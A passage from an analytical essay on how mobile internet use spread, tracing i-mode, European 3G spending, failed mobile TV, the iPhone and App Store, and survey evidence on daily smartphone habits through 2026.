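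The most important difference was probably how people paid. Rose writes in *Pocket Monster* that DoCoMo charged customers for the amount of data they sent and received, whereas most networks outside Japan charged for connection time. An i-mode user could read a page slowly, or wait for one to load, at no extra cost.

DoCoMo also made it easy to publish and to get paid. Publishers wrote i-mode pages in a compact version of HTML, the language of ordinary web pages. Rose counted about 1,800 official sites, which DoCoMo checked for quality, and some 46,000 others that anyone could reach by typing in an address. Official sites could charge 100 to 300 yen a month (about $0.85 to $2.50). DoCoMo added the charge to the customer's phone bill and kept 9 percent. In RCR Wireless's *Mobile content business flourishes in Japan*, an executive at Cybird, which made i-mode content, credited this arrangement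 for the industry's success. Funk, in *The Mobile Internet Market*, also describes a feedback effect in which more users drew more sites, which in turn drew more users.

Some people attribute i-mode's success to Japanese circumstances, such as long train journeys and a shortage of home computers. Figures in a teaching case by Krishnamurthy (2001) partly support the explanation about computers. About 8 million Japanese went online only by phone, but another 15 million used both a phone and a computer, so nearly two thirds of mobile internet users had another way to get online. The WAP standard doesn't explain the difference between Japan and other countries. According to a paper on the website of W3C (2000), the web's standards body, WAP was doing well in Japan and the United States, and its trouble in Europe came from incompatible browsers, since a page written for one often ran badly on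 another.

i-mode did not travel well. The British carrier O2 had high hopes for it in early 2006 and took a modest 15 percent of what publishers charged, but by July 2007 both O2 and Telstra, in Australia, had failed with it. The Register (2007) argued that they had mistaken an experience suited to Japanese culture for a technology they could import. That may be so, but O2 also launched i-mode more than six years after DoCoMo did, when British customers already had the habit of texting.

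### The 3G auctions and video calling

By then, European carriers had committed enormous sums to third-generation (3G) networks, which could carry data many times faster. Binmore and Klemperer (2002), who advised the British government on its sale of 3G licences, report in *The Biggest Auction Ever* that the five licences raised £22.5 billion in April 2000, about 2.5 percent of the country's annual income. Carriers had originally paid only about £40,000 for the previous generation. More than a year after the sale, Binmore and Klemperer wrote that the nature of 3G's final products "remains uncertain even today".

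Reuters reported in September 2005 that carriers across Europe had spent around €100 billion on 3G licences. By then 20 million Europeans had subscribed to 3G, so the licences alone had cost about €5,000 per subscriber. The carriers badly needed a use that people would pay extra for, and the industry kept asking what 3G's killer app would be.

Their first candidate was video calling, which DoCoMo had offered since 2001. DoCoMo's video traffic grew from 9 million minutes at the start of 2004 to almost 17 million by March 2005, according to *Video phones to sacrifice early profits* (2006). The average subscriber was spending less time on video calls, because DoCoMo's 3G subscribers roughly quadrupled in the year to March 2005, but industry observers took the growth in total traffic as a sign of latent demand. One woman in Stockholm told Reuters that she had chosen a 3G carrier for its cheap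 voice calls and saw no need to see the person she was talking to.

By the end of 2005, just over 7 percent of mobile users in Britain had 3G phones, according to *The blurred vision of 3G* (Webb, 2006). Only about one in ten of those 3G users, or less than 1 percent of all mobile users, watched a short video on their phone in the last quarter of that year. An analyst told Webb that the carriers had let the technology determine which services they offered. Later in 2006, Vodafone conceded that video calling had flopped (Digital Lifestyles, *Vodafone Admits That Video Calling Has Flopped*).

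### Broadcast television on phones

The next candidate was television. Two systems, DVB-H in Europe and Qualcomm's MediaFLO in the United States, broadcast channels directly to phones that had a special receiver, so thousands of people could watch without overloading the mobile network. Early trials were encouraging. Participants in an O2 trial in Oxford watched an average of three hours a week. The European Commission (2007) cited estimates of 200 million to 500 million customers worldwide by 2011. When the European Commission (2008) endorsed DVB-H, it gave only the higher number in its press release.

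| Service | What its owners hoped for or spent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Italia (DVB-H) | 7 million active users by 2011; €220 million for a television channel | Began giving the service away |
| KPN, Netherlands (DVB-H) | Ten live channels and two premium ones, from 2008 | 40,000 customers within a year, then 20,000; closed June 2011 |
| FLO TV, United States (MediaFLO) | National network, from March 2007 | About 1 million sign-ups in 45 months; closed March 2011 |

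The Italian figures come from Pekic's *End of road for mobile TV in Italy* (2010), and the Dutch figures from Telecompaper's *KPN abandons DVB-H mobile TV service*. KPN lost customers as manufacturers stopped releasing phones that could receive the signal. Kapko points out in *FLO TV racked up 1 million customers in 45 months* (2010) that many of FLO TV's million customers had joined on free trials, and that Qualcomm never disclosed how many left. Qualcomm's chief executive, Paul Jacobs, blamed the format, saying "Nobody wants a TV when it's time-based," though live sport was the exception.

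Customer surveys had predicted for years that mobile video would be very popular, according to TV Technology's *Qualcomm shuts down FLO TV*. The surveys were partly right, since people ignored FLO TV partly because new smartphones could already play free video from the internet. Mobile broadcast television did much better in Japan and South Korea, which together had 20 million mobile TV customers in 2008, more than 30 times as many as the European Union, according to Digital TV News's *European Commission strategy for Mobile TV in Europe endorsed by Member States*. Most of those broadcasts were free, and many ordinary handsets there came with a receiver. The difference shows that price and built-in receivers mattered, though the figure only counts customers.

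### Whether people pay for connection or content

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, had predicted much of this before the 3G networks opened. In *Content is Not King* (2001), he argued that people have always paid more to communicate with one another than to receive "content", which he defined as material that professionals prepare for a large audience. In 1832 newspapers made up as much as 95 percent of the weight of the American mail but brought in at most 15 percent of its revenue, and letters brought in the rest. In Budapest around 1900, a telephone news and entertainment service cost 18 forints a year, while an ordinary telephone line cost 150.

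Odlyzko saw the same pattern in mobile phones. WAP, which delivered content, disappointed the industry, while text messaging in Britain grew almost ninefold in a year, from 159 million messages in the second quarter of 1999 to 1.42 billion in the same quarter of 2000. He predicted that 3G would mainly increase voice calls, that music and video would come much later, and that real wireless broadband would probably not arrive until 4G.

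By Odlyzko's own figures, American households spent about $133 billion on content in 1997 and only $85 billion on telephone service. He replied that content companies must spend much of their income making content, which leaves less to pay for a network, and that businesses paid most of the country's telephone bill. His reply defends his advice to carriers, but it weakens his broader claim about what ordinary people value.

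For the first few years of 3G he was largely right. Techdirt's *Oh Yeah, Voice Might Be Important* described a 2004 study that found customers of the British 3G carrier 3 mostly used their phones for voice, even though the company heavily promoted video calls. A year later, voice still brought in most of the revenue on Europe's 3G networks. i-mode fits his argument less well. Its users sent a lot of e-mail, as he would have expected, but millions of them also paid for content once it was cheap and charged to their phone bills.

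His prediction about 4G was too pessimistic, because smartphone owners became heavy users of data while still on 3G. His measure, what people pay for, is also a poor guide to what they do every day. For example, someone may pay a carrier a flat monthly fee for the connection and then watch free videos all evening.

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst who covered telecoms in 2000, thinks the industry was asking the wrong question. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, a 2025 essay mainly about AI, he recalls that everyone wanted to know what 3G's killer app would be. He writes that it turned out to be "having the internet in your pocket", though somebody had to do it in a different way. Calling internet access the killer app for mobile internet is close to circular, but it rules out the single use that carriers were looking for. It also matches the web in 2000, which people visited daily for many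 small purposes. His point about doing it differently is harder to assess, because WAP and i-mode had both put a version of the internet in people's pockets, and only i-mode succeeded.

### What was missing in 2006

| Missing for most people | What already existed | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| A touch interface for fingers | Touchscreens on the Simon and, with a stylus, on Palm devices; multi-touch in laboratories since the 1980s | Invention, and the engineering to fit it in a phone |
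| A full web browser | Nokia had one on some phones by 2006 | Mostly engineering |
| Flat-rate data | Offered in Japan from 2003 and on a few American devices | Commercial terms |
| Network speed | 3G in Japan from 2001 and Britain from 2003 | Invention complete; coverage and handsets lacking |
| Easy software distribution | i-mode's official menu; thousands of programs for Palm and Nokia phones | Mostly commercial terms |

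Only the touch interface still needed much new invention, and researchers had done the basic work on it decades earlier. Nokia's browser could display ordinary web pages, but owners had to navigate them on a small screen with a keypad. A better screen and better controls would have made the same browser more useful.

Carriers could introduce flat-rate data without any new technology, simply by changing their prices, but they risked overloading their networks and losing the income from metered use. Faster connections depended on money already committed to masts and on manufacturers making attractive 3G phones. Software was available, but owners often had to find a program on a website, pay for it separately and load it from a computer, while carriers controlled the menus on the phones they sold. DoCoMo had shown by 1999 that a carrier could let outside publishers onto its service, collect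 their fees and keep only 9 percent. Few carriers elsewhere offered similar terms for most of the next eight years.

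## 2007 to 2011: the iPhone's first four years

Apple's iPhone went on sale in the United States on the evening of June 29, 2007. It cost $499 with 4 gigabytes of storage or $599 with 8. Buyers also had to sign a two-year contract with AT&T, which CTV News had reported would be the only carrier to offer the phone. Apple (2007) and AT&T announced plans that started at $59.99 a month, with a $36 activation fee, so the cheapest iPhone on the cheapest plan cost about $1,975 over two years. Every plan included unlimited data, which few American phone users had at the time.

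### What the first iPhone could do

Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, had introduced the phone that January as three products in one: an iPod with a wide screen, a mobile phone and an internet device. In the transcript in All About Steve Jobs' *Macworld 2007*, Jobs complained that existing smartphones had buttons fixed in plastic. The buttons were the same for every program, and a manufacturer could not add one later for a new idea. A large touchscreen could show whatever controls each program needed.

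When he came to the phone, Jobs said, "The killer app is making calls." He said that most people still dialled every number by hand or used their recent calls as an address book. Apple offered a contact list copied from the owner's computer and "visual voicemail", which let people pick a message from a list instead of listening to all of them in order. Jobs demonstrated music first, then calls, texts and photographs, and only then e-mail, the Safari web browser and Google Maps.

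In 2007, the first iPhone lacked several features that some rival phones already had. It used EDGE, a slower network than 3G, and had no GPS. According to Make Tech Easier, it could not record video or copy and paste text. Owners also could not install programs from other companies, although Palm and Nokia owners had been doing so for years.

### Sales, prices and the App Store

Apple (2008) reported selling 270,000 iPhones in the quarter that ended on June 30, 2007, the day after the launch. Sales then slowed. In early September Apple (2007) cut the price of the 8-gigabyte model from $599 to $399, and within about a week, 74 days after the launch, it sold its millionth iPhone. From April to June 2008 it sold only 717,000, perhaps because many customers were waiting for the next model. Apple sold 6.1 million original iPhones in all, according to Computerwoche's *Strong sales give Apple $1.14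 billion profit*. Even if Americans had bought all of them, fewer than 3 percent of the 219 million mobile subscribers in the United States would have had one.

Apple released the iPhone 3G in July 2008. It cost $199 with a new two-year AT&T contract, and added 3G, GPS and support for the mail servers that many companies used (Apple, 2008). Apple sold a million in the first weekend. Between July and September it sold 6.8 million iPhones, more than the original model had sold in total. The price, the network and the software all changed within a few days, and Apple was selling the phone in more countries, so nobody can tell from these sales how much each change contributed.

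Apple opened its App Store at the same time, a year after the first iPhone, with just over 500 apps (AppleInsider, *iPhone App Store downloads top 10 million in first weekend*). By the following Monday the store had more than 800 apps, over 200 of them free, and people had downloaded 10 million copies (Apple, *iPhone App Store Downloads Top 10 Million in First Weekend*, 2008). Eight weeks later it had more than 3,000 apps and 100 million downloads (Apple, *App Store Downloads Top 100 Million Worldwide*, 2008). Both download totals include the iPod touch, a music player that ran the same apps.

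People downloaded more than 3 million apps a day in the App Store's first weekend but only about 1.6 million a day over the next eight weeks, even though the number of available apps almost quadrupled. Some of the early rush was probably curiosity, and a download does not show that anyone opened the app twice. But few people had used downloaded software on a phone before. In March 2008, only 4.9 percent of American mobile subscribers had used a downloaded application in the previous month, according to M:Metrics' *Americans Spend More Than 4.5 Hours Per Month Browsing on Smartphones* (2008).

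The App Store solved much the same commercial problem that DoCoMo had solved with i-mode in 1999. iPhone owners could find an app on the phone, install it over the air and pay through an account they already had. By mid-2011 they could choose from about 425,000 apps.

Google's Android operating system is often credited with making smartphones cheaper, because manufacturers could use it without paying Google for a licence, which let many of them sell smartphones at a range of prices. But Apple made its own largest price cuts before the first Android phone, the G1, went on sale in October 2008. The best evidence for Android's effect is indirect. Datamation's *35% of U.S. Adults Use Smartphones* (2011) reports a Pew survey from May 2011 in which 35 percent of American smartphone owners had an Android phone, compared with 24 percent each for the iPhone and BlackBerry. Android was especially common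 among young adults and African-Americans, while the iPhone and BlackBerry were most common among graduates and well-off people.

This pattern is consistent with cheaper Android phones bringing in people who could not afford an iPhone. But customers of other carriers may instead have chosen Android to avoid switching to AT&T, which was the only American carrier with the iPhone until early 2011.

### What the first owners did with it

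M:Metrics, a firm that measured how people used their phones, surveyed 31,389 American mobile subscribers in the three months to January 2008. The iPhone had been on sale for about seven months by the end of the survey, and the App Store did not yet exist. The table gives the main results from M:Metrics' *85 percent of iPhone users browse the mobile Web* (2008).

| Did this during the month | iPhone owners | All smartphone owners | All mobile subscribers |
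|---|---|---|---|
| Read news or information in the browser | 84.8% | 58.2% | 13.1% |
| Listened to music | 74.1% | 27.9% | 6.7% |
| Searched the web | 58.6% | 37.0% | 6.1% |
| Visited a social networking site or blog | 49.7% | 19.4% | 4.2% |
| Used Google Maps | 36% | – | 2.6% |
| Watched television or video | 30.9% | 14.2% | 4.6% |

iPhone owners were more than six times as likely as the average subscriber to read news or information in the browser, and almost twelve times as likely to visit a social site. Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in *iPhone owners 10 times more likely to search the web*, took the lesson to be that people will use the mobile web if somebody gives them a decent device for it. He also pointed out that the smartphone column includes iPhones, so the gap between the iPhone and its rivals was wider than it appears.

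iPhone owners were more likely than other subscribers to be male, be aged 25 to 34, have a degree and earn more than $100,000 a year. People like that probably used the internet more on any device. This weakens the comparison with all subscribers, but it doesn't explain the gap between the iPhone and other smartphones, whose owners had a very similar profile.

Unlimited data is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Every iPhone on AT&T came with it, and Mark Donovan, an analyst at M:Metrics, said that people used far more mobile content on any phone once they stopped fearing a surprise bill. The firm's other survey, which used software to meter the smartphones of 3,500 Americans and Britons, none of whom had an iPhone, supports him. In March 2008 the Americans who used the mobile web spent 4 hours and 38 minutes browsing, about nine minutes a day, while the British spent 2 hours and 25 minutes.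 In the United States 10.9 percent of users had unlimited plans, compared with 2.3 percent in Britain. American smartphones also more often had full keyboards, so the data plans may not account for the whole difference. Still, American smartphone users' browsing time on phones made by Apple's competitors had risen by 89 percent in a year.

M:Metrics also asked only whether people had done something during the month, not how often, so these figures do not measure daily use. Three of the listed uses had reached more than half of owners and were probably becoming settled: reading in the browser, listening to music and searching the web. Maps and social networking had not yet reached half.

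Even with these reservations, iPhone owners found the phone's core uses within months. American families with a home computer in 1984 had mostly been learning how to use it. iPhone owners had an easier start because they already read news, searched the web and played music on computers and iPods. They lacked a convenient way to do these things away from a desk. The phone itself took years to reach more people.

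### Reach and daily use in 2011

Pew Research Center first measured smartphone ownership separately in a telephone survey of 2,277 adults in April and May 2011. Its report, *Smartphone Adoption and Usage*, found that 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone, or 42 percent of those with a mobile phone. The platform shares above imply that about one adult in twelve had an iPhone nearly four years after its launch.

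Smartphone ownership was hard to measure because many people did not know what kind of phone they had. When Pew Research Center asked mobile phone owners whether theirs was a smartphone, 14 percent could not say. Pew's *Smartphone Adoption and Usage* therefore counted anyone who either called their phone a smartphone or named a smartphone system such as Android or BlackBerry. By that measure, 42 percent of mobile phone owners had a smartphone. Two commercial surveys from about the same time gave lower figures. Nielsen found 37 percent, and ComScore, which included teenagers, found 32 percent.

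Smartphone ownership also varied widely by age and income. Fifty-eight percent of people aged 25 to 34 had a smartphone, compared with about one in ten of those over 65. In households earning $75,000 or more, 59 percent of adults had one, compared with 22 percent in households earning less than $30,000. But among adults under 30 in those poorer households, 39 percent had one, slightly above the national average.

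Pew Research Center found that 87 percent of smartphone owners used the phone for the internet or e-mail, and 68 percent did so on a typical day. A quarter of owners went online mostly by phone, although most of them also had a computer at home. Among owners under 30, 81 percent went online by phone on a typical day. Pew found relatively little variation among other groups of owners, but large differences between groups in who had a smartphone.

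Four years after the iPhone's launch, only 23 percent of all American adults went online with a smartphone on a typical day, according to the Pew table that MediaPost reproduced. That is the figure to compare with the share of adults who use chatbots daily. If ComScore's lower estimate of smartphone ownership was right, the share was closer to 18 percent.

The 68 percent of smartphone owners is somewhat higher than the 60 percent of internet users who went online on a typical day in March 2000. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because many smartphone owners had used the internet for a decade before buying the phone.

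### Thirty-four sessions a day

Someone who picks up a phone once a day and someone who picks it up a hundred times both count as one daily user. To see the difference, researchers began to install software that recorded when a phone's screen was on and which app its owner was using. These logs avoid the errors people make when they estimate their own use.

Falaki, Mahajan and colleagues studied 255 smartphone users for *Diversity in Smartphone Usage* (2010). They gave Android phones with unlimited plans to 16 high school students and 17 office workers, and followed most of them for about two months. They also analysed logs that another organisation had collected from 222 British and American Windows Mobile users, whose phones and service it had paid for.

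For *Falling Asleep with Angry Birds, Facebook and Kindle* (2011), Böhmer, Hecht and colleagues released an Android app that recommended other apps and recorded every half second which app was on the screen. They collected data from 4,125 people between August 2010 and January 2011. *Habits make smartphone use more pervasive* (2011), by Oulasvirta, Rattenbury and colleagues, compared 136 Americans who had owned a G1 for at least a month with 160 laptop users.

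| | Falaki and colleagues | Böhmer and colleagues | Oulasvirta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Android and Windows Mobile | Android | Android G1 |
| Time in use per day | 30 to 500 minutes (Android users) | 59 minutes on average | about 160 minutes (median) |
| Sessions per day | 10 to 200 | – | 34 (median) |
| Length of a session | 10 to 250 seconds on average, depending on the user | Half under 5 seconds | – |
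| Sessions with a single app | 89% (Windows Mobile users) | 68% | – |

The estimates of daily time differ by far more than sampling error could explain. Böhmer and colleagues left out the home screen, which took 22 percent of the time in the G1 study, but that explains only part of the gap. Their participants were also a particular kind of user, because they had to install an app for finding other apps, which many had heard about from technology blogs. The researchers counted a session as continuing if the phone was off for less than 30 seconds, which probably increased the number of apps per session.

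The studies agree that people turned to their phones many times a day, usually for one thing, and quickly put them away again. By contrast, the laptop users in Oulasvirta and colleagues' comparison had a median of 7 sessions a day and used the machine for about 87 minutes, in a smaller part of the day. According to an Ericsson survey that Time covered in 2011, people had used the internet in "chunks" before smartphones, but 35 percent of American Android and iPhone owners now used apps before getting out of bed.

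Falaki and colleagues' users spent more time on communication than on anything else, 44 percent in the Android group and 49 percent in the Windows Mobile group. Browsing, which included social networking, took 10 to 12 percent. In Böhmer and colleagues' logs, half of all sessions began with a communication app. Jobs was therefore right that a smartphone was mainly for keeping in touch, and so was Odlyzko, who had argued that people value this above professional content. But voice calls were no longer the main way to do it. On the G1s, calls took 9 percent of the time and text messages about 20 percent.

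The excitement of a new phone does not seem to explain this, because Falaki and colleagues found that people used their phones about as much in the second half of their records as in the first. Students and office workers spent similar amounts of time on their phones, as did people who wanted one for business and people who wanted one for their social life. Within each group, however, individuals differed by a factor of ten or more. The researchers did not compare rich and poor users, so they could not determine how far income explains the M:Metrics results.

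### How checking became a habit

Oulasvirta and colleagues follow psychologists in defining a habit as an automatic action set off by a cue, such as a place, a mood or a preceding action, rather than simply a frequent one. They searched the logs for actions that people carried out very fast, in almost the same way each time and in response to the same cue. They found a "checking habit", in which the owner opens the phone for a few seconds to look at the home screen or at one source of changing information, such as e-mail or Facebook.

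Researchers made a rough measure of habitual use by counting sessions that lasted less than about 30 seconds, began at least 10 minutes after the previous one and were spent mostly in apps with news, messages or other fresh content. G1 owners averaged 3.4 of these sessions a day, and laptop users averaged 0.4. Both numbers are probably too low because the measure misses habitual use within longer sessions.

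To identify the cues, the researchers gave Nokia N97 smartphones to 12 students in Helsinki and asked them to keep a diary for the first two weeks. Nine of the 12 reported at least one potential habit, a use they repeated 10 times or more, most often checking e-mail, Facebook or the news. On average, just 1.35 situations, such as a lecture or a bus ride, accounted for at least half of a potential habit's occurrences. The students mostly checked their phones when they were alone and had little else to do, and did so less at weekends. Boredom was also a common motive in Pew's 2011 survey, in which 70 percent of mobile phone owners under 29 said they used their phones to relieve it, according to The Journalist's Resource.

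These findings suggest how short sessions turn into habit. A student who is bored on the bus takes out the phone and within seconds finds a message, a headline or a friend's news, and the ride seems shorter. The next time the student is bored on the bus, the phone comes to mind sooner, and after enough repetitions the student takes it out without deciding to. Even an empty inbox can be a reward, because the owner learns that nothing important has happened. A laptop offers the same information, but few people have one open on a bus, and starting it up takes longer than the check itself. Because the phone is always within reach, seeing it can become a cue, just as boredom is.

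The strongest evidence that fresh content causes checking comes from an experiment that Oulasvirta and colleagues ran in 2004 and 2005, before the iPhone existed. They used the Nokia 6600, a smartphone with a small screen and a keypad. After recording people's normal use, they added live information to the phone's contact list, including which district each contact was in and whether the contact had recently used their phone. People went from waking the phone for a quick look 5.4 times a day to 12.1 times. They had scrolled through the contact list about once every ten days, but now did so almost daily. Their use of other applications also rose, from 9.7 to 16 times a day.

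The researchers suggested, based on that last result, that checking is a "gateway", meaning that people open the phone for one thing and then go on to use it for another. The evidence for this is weak. The before-and-after comparison covered only a family of four and five friends from one school, and some of the increase may have had other causes. Among the G1 owners, people who checked more often spent a larger share of their time on apps with fresh content, but the relationship explained only about 3 percent of the variation between them.

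The rise in checking is easier to believe, because it was large and fits the other two studies. People more than doubled their checking once their phones displayed new information, even though the model was first sold in 2003 and had no touchscreen or App Store. Most phone owners at the time had little live information to check and often paid each time they looked, while iPhone buyers had a browser that was comfortable to use and a data plan that let them look again at no extra charge.

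## 2011 to 2025: which smartphone uses settled into daily life

The 2011 survey that found that 35 percent of American adults owned smartphones also covered what people did with their phones. *Americans and their cell phones* (Smith, 2011) compared 688 smartphone owners with 1,226 owners of simpler mobile phones.

| Used their phone to | Smartphone owners | Owners of other mobile phones |
|---|---|---|
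| Send or receive texts | 92% | 59% |
| Take a picture | 92% | 59% |
| Go online | 84% | 15% |
| Send or receive e-mail | 76% | 10% |
| Play a game | 64% | 14% |
| Play music | 64% | 12% |
| Visit a social networking site | 59% | 8% |
| Watch a video | 54% | 5% |
| Bank | 37% | 5% |
| Use Twitter | 15% | under 1% |
| Make a video call | 13% | 1% |

The two most common smartphone uses, texting and taking pictures, were not new, since most people with simpler phones already did both. Smartphones mainly widened the range of things people did with their phones. Smartphone owners did an average of nine of the 15 activities on Smith's full list, compared with 2.5 for owners of other phones. But respondents reported whether they ever did each activity, and early internet surveys had already shown how much such answers overstate daily use.

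### Ownership and daily use

Smartphone ownership among American adults passed 50 percent in January 2013, five and a half years after the first iPhone went on sale, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). It reached 77 percent in late 2016 and 85 percent in early 2021. Pew then switched from telephone polls to web and mail, which may account for some of the rise to 90 percent in 2023. Ownership has been 91 percent in each of the three years since, so it appears to have levelled off.

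The rise in smartphone ownership was less smooth than it looks on a chart. Estimates from Pew's polls in the last three months of 2014 range from 59 to 68 percent. But those differences are small compared with the increase among Americans aged 65 and over, from 27 percent in late 2014 to 79 percent by 2026.

Daily use rose along with ownership. In 2011, 23 percent of all adults went online with a smartphone on a typical day. A year later, 90 percent of smartphone owners used the phone to go online, and 81 percent of those did so on a typical day (Smith, *17% of cell phone owners do most of their online browsing*, 2012). Since 46 percent of adults had a smartphone by then, about 34 percent of all adults went online with one on a typical day. Roughly three quarters of the increase came from more people owning smartphones, and the rest from heavier use among owners. Unlike the casual owners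 in the invented town, the new owners did not lower the rate of daily use.

In a survey from May and June 2026, 26 percent of adults said they used their smartphone almost constantly, 60 percent several times a day and 3 percent about once a day, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*. Together, that is 89 percent who use one daily, though the question covers any use, including calls, so it is broader than the 2011 measure. Still, nearly all smartphone owners now use one daily, which was not yet true of internet users in 2000.

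### One hour at a time

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Smartphone Use in 2015* (2015) describes a study Pew ran in November 2014 to learn what people used their smartphones for during the day. Using a method called experience sampling, researchers contacted smartphone owners twice a day for a week and asked what they had done with their phones in the previous hour, which people can remember much better than the past month. The surveys went out at 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on the first day, and an hour later each day after that. Of the 1,635 people who answered at least once, the analysis covers the 1,035 who completed ten or more of the 14 surveys.

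Texting was the most common use. Ninety-seven percent of owners reported in at least one survey that they had texted in the previous hour, and the average owner reported it in seven surveys, or about half the hours sampled. Owners reported using e-mail in an average of 5.3 surveys, using the web in 4.4 and making calls in 4.1. Texting had not replaced calling, as the people who texted most often reported calls in an average of 6.4 surveys, compared with 2.6 among those who texted least.

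The method works less well for occasional uses. Someone who opened a map once a day, at a random waking hour, would have had about a 40 percent chance of missing all 14 sampled hours. The study's finding that 41 percent of owners used maps therefore underestimates how many did so that week. The study probably overstates heavy use, because people who answer at least ten surveys on schedule are likely to be attentive phone users, and many took the surveys in an app on the phone itself. Pew found that their demographics differed only marginally from those of the other participants, but that is weak evidence that they were no more attached to their phones.

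Texting was probably the first universal everyday use of a mobile phone. By late 2014, about two thirds of adults had a smartphone and nearly all of those owners texted, as did many people with simpler phones. Given how often the study found people texting, most adults probably texted on most days.

Comparing the study with Smith's 2011 survey shows how use changed among younger and older owners. The 2014 figures come from Pew Research Center's *The Smartphone Difference* (2015), the full report on both the study and a larger survey from the month before.

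| | Aged 18–29: ever, 2011 | Aged 18–29: in the sampled hours, 2014 | Aged 50+: ever, 2011 | Aged 50+: in the sampled hours, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 99% | 100% | 78% | 92% |
| Internet | 94% | 97% | 66% | 80% |
| E-mail | 82% | 91% | 62% | 87% |
| Social networking | 76% | 91% | 32% | 55% |
| Video | 72% | 75% | 25% | 31% |
| Music | 83% | 64% | 39% | 21% |

The 2014 measure is much stricter because it counts only what people did during 14 particular hours, so a lower figure doesn't mean that a use declined, but a higher one probably means that it grew. Among owners over 50, e-mail rose by 25 percentage points and social networking by 23, even though many of these owners had bought their first smartphone since 2011. These late adopters seem to have used the phone at least as widely as early ones, although late adopters are often less enthusiastic. The groups were small (177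 to 240 people each in 2011), so differences of a few points mean little.

### Three kinds of use

The uses in these surveys fall into three groups. Some *carried over* from older devices, such as texting, calls, photographs, e-mail, music and games. Others *gained from portability*. People already looked up directions, read Facebook, watched videos and checked their bank balance on a computer, but these were more useful on a device always within reach. A few were *new*, in that nobody could have offered them until many people carried a connected phone.

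| Use | Kind | Practical on American phones from about | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | Carried over | 1990s | 92% of owners ever (2011) | 97% of owners in the sampled hours (2014) |
| Photographs | Carried over | early 2000s | 92% of owners ever (2011) | 60% of owners in the sampled hours (2014) |
| Social media | Gained from portability | 2007 | 59% of owners ever (2011) | 75% of owners in the sampled hours (2014) |
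| Video | Gained from portability | 2007 | 54% of owners ever (2011) | 75% of owners under 30 and 31% of those over 50 in the sampled hours (2014) |
| Driving directions | Gained from portability | 2008 | 65% of owners ever, 15% on a typical day (2012) | 67% of owners at least occasionally, 31% frequently (2014) |
| Banking | Gained from portability | 2007 | Main method for 15% of households with a bank account (2017) | Main method for 48% (2023) |
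| Ride-hailing | New | 2010 | 11% of owners at least occasionally (2014) | 36% of adults ever (2018) |
| Paying in shops | New | 2011 | Apple Pay in 8.9% of eligible purchases (2024) | 10.2% (2025) |

Uses carried over from earlier devices settled almost immediately because owners already had the habit. Social media and video settled nearly as quickly, since more than half of owners had used each on their phones by 2011. YouTube and Facebook, both older than the iPhone, are still the most widely used online platforms, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026).

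Portability was also the main reason people gave for preferring the phone. In Smith's 2012 survey, 31 percent of those who went online by phone did so more often than on any other device. When asked why, 64 percent of this group cited convenience, such as always having the phone with them. Only 10 percent said they had no other way to get online, although 30 percent had no broadband at home.

Like the web in 2000, the phone was useful for many small purposes, many of them too occasional to look like habits. Pew Research Center's *Just-in-time Information through Mobile Connections* lists seven things that mobile phone owners surveyed in spring 2012 had used their phones to do in the previous 30 days. They included arranging to meet someone (41 percent), deciding whether to visit a restaurant or other business (30 percent) and settling an argument (27 percent). No item reached half of owners,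 but 70 percent of them, and 86 percent of smartphone owners, had done at least one.

### Directions

Turn-by-turn driving directions are the clearest example of a feature that most smartphone owners used but few used every day. In the same 2012 survey, 65 percent of smartphone owners had used them, but only 15 percent did so on a typical day. That 15 percent amounted to about 7 percent of all adults, five years after Jobs had demonstrated Google Maps on the first iPhone.

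Smartphone owners took to location services quickly. The share who used their phones for directions or recommendations based on their location rose from 55 percent in May 2011 to 74 percent in early 2012, according to Pew Research Center's *Three-quarters of smartphone owners use location-based services*. By October 2014, 67 percent used turn-by-turn directions at least occasionally and 31 percent used them frequently. Pew found that owners under 30 were the most likely to use them, with 80 percent doing so at least occasionally.

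Few people need directions to their own workplace, so even a perfect map would go unused on many days. The low daily figure therefore does not show that the maps were poor. Driving directions were a settled use by 2014, and perhaps by 2012, though far from everyone used them every day.

Cost and reliability still limited some uses in 2014, seven years after the iPhone's launch. AT&T had stopped selling unlimited data to new customers in 2010, and in a 2014 survey, 37 percent of smartphone owners said they reached their data limit at least occasionally. Nearly half said apps sometimes did not work properly, and 23 percent had at some point cancelled or suspended their service because they could not afford it. That share was 44 percent among owners in households earning less than $30,000 a year. When asked about their phone, 54 percent of owners described it as "not always needed", while 46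 percent said they couldn't live without it.

### Banking

Banking took longer to become an everyday smartphone use than maps or social media. It also has the best long-term record, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the American agency that insures bank deposits, surveys households about it every two years.

*2023 FDIC National Survey of Unbanked and Underbanked Households* (Christensen, Presler and Weinstein, 2024) reports the main way households with a bank account accessed it.

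| Main method | 2013 | 2017 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 5.5% | 15.1% | 34.0% | 48.3% |
| Computer or tablet | 33.2% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| Bank teller | 33.3% | 24.8% | 21.0% | 15.1% |

Many more households used mobile banking than relied on it as their main way of banking. The share that used it rose from 23.2 percent in 2013 to 40.4 percent in 2017, according to regreport.info's *Rates of ‘unbanked, underbanked’ households fell in 2017, report states* (2018). It was the main method for about a quarter of the households that used it in 2013 and more than a third in 2017. People seem to have started by checking balances on their phones while doing most of their banking elsewhere, and switched later.

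The biggest jump in phone banking came between 2017 and 2019, before the pandemic closed bank branches. Computer banking fell by 14 percentage points in those two years, while teller use fell by only 4. This suggests that most of the new phone bankers had already stopped relying on branches and switched because a phone was more convenient than a computer.

Age still makes a large difference. In 2023 the phone was the main way of banking for about three quarters of households headed by someone under 35, but for only 19 percent of those headed by someone 65 or over. Most older people have a smartphone, so ownership alone does not explain the gap. Habit and trust probably matter more. A person who has visited the same branch for thirty years gains little by learning an app, and may fear losing money to a mistake or fraud.

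### Why ride-hailing took longer

Ride-hailing shows how much a new use can depend on besides the phone. A rider asks for a car in an app, which sends the phone's location to the company. The company offers the trip to a driver nearby, who accepts it on another phone and follows a map to the rider. At the end, the company charges the rider's card and pays the driver a share. For all this to work, a ride-hailing company needs several complements:

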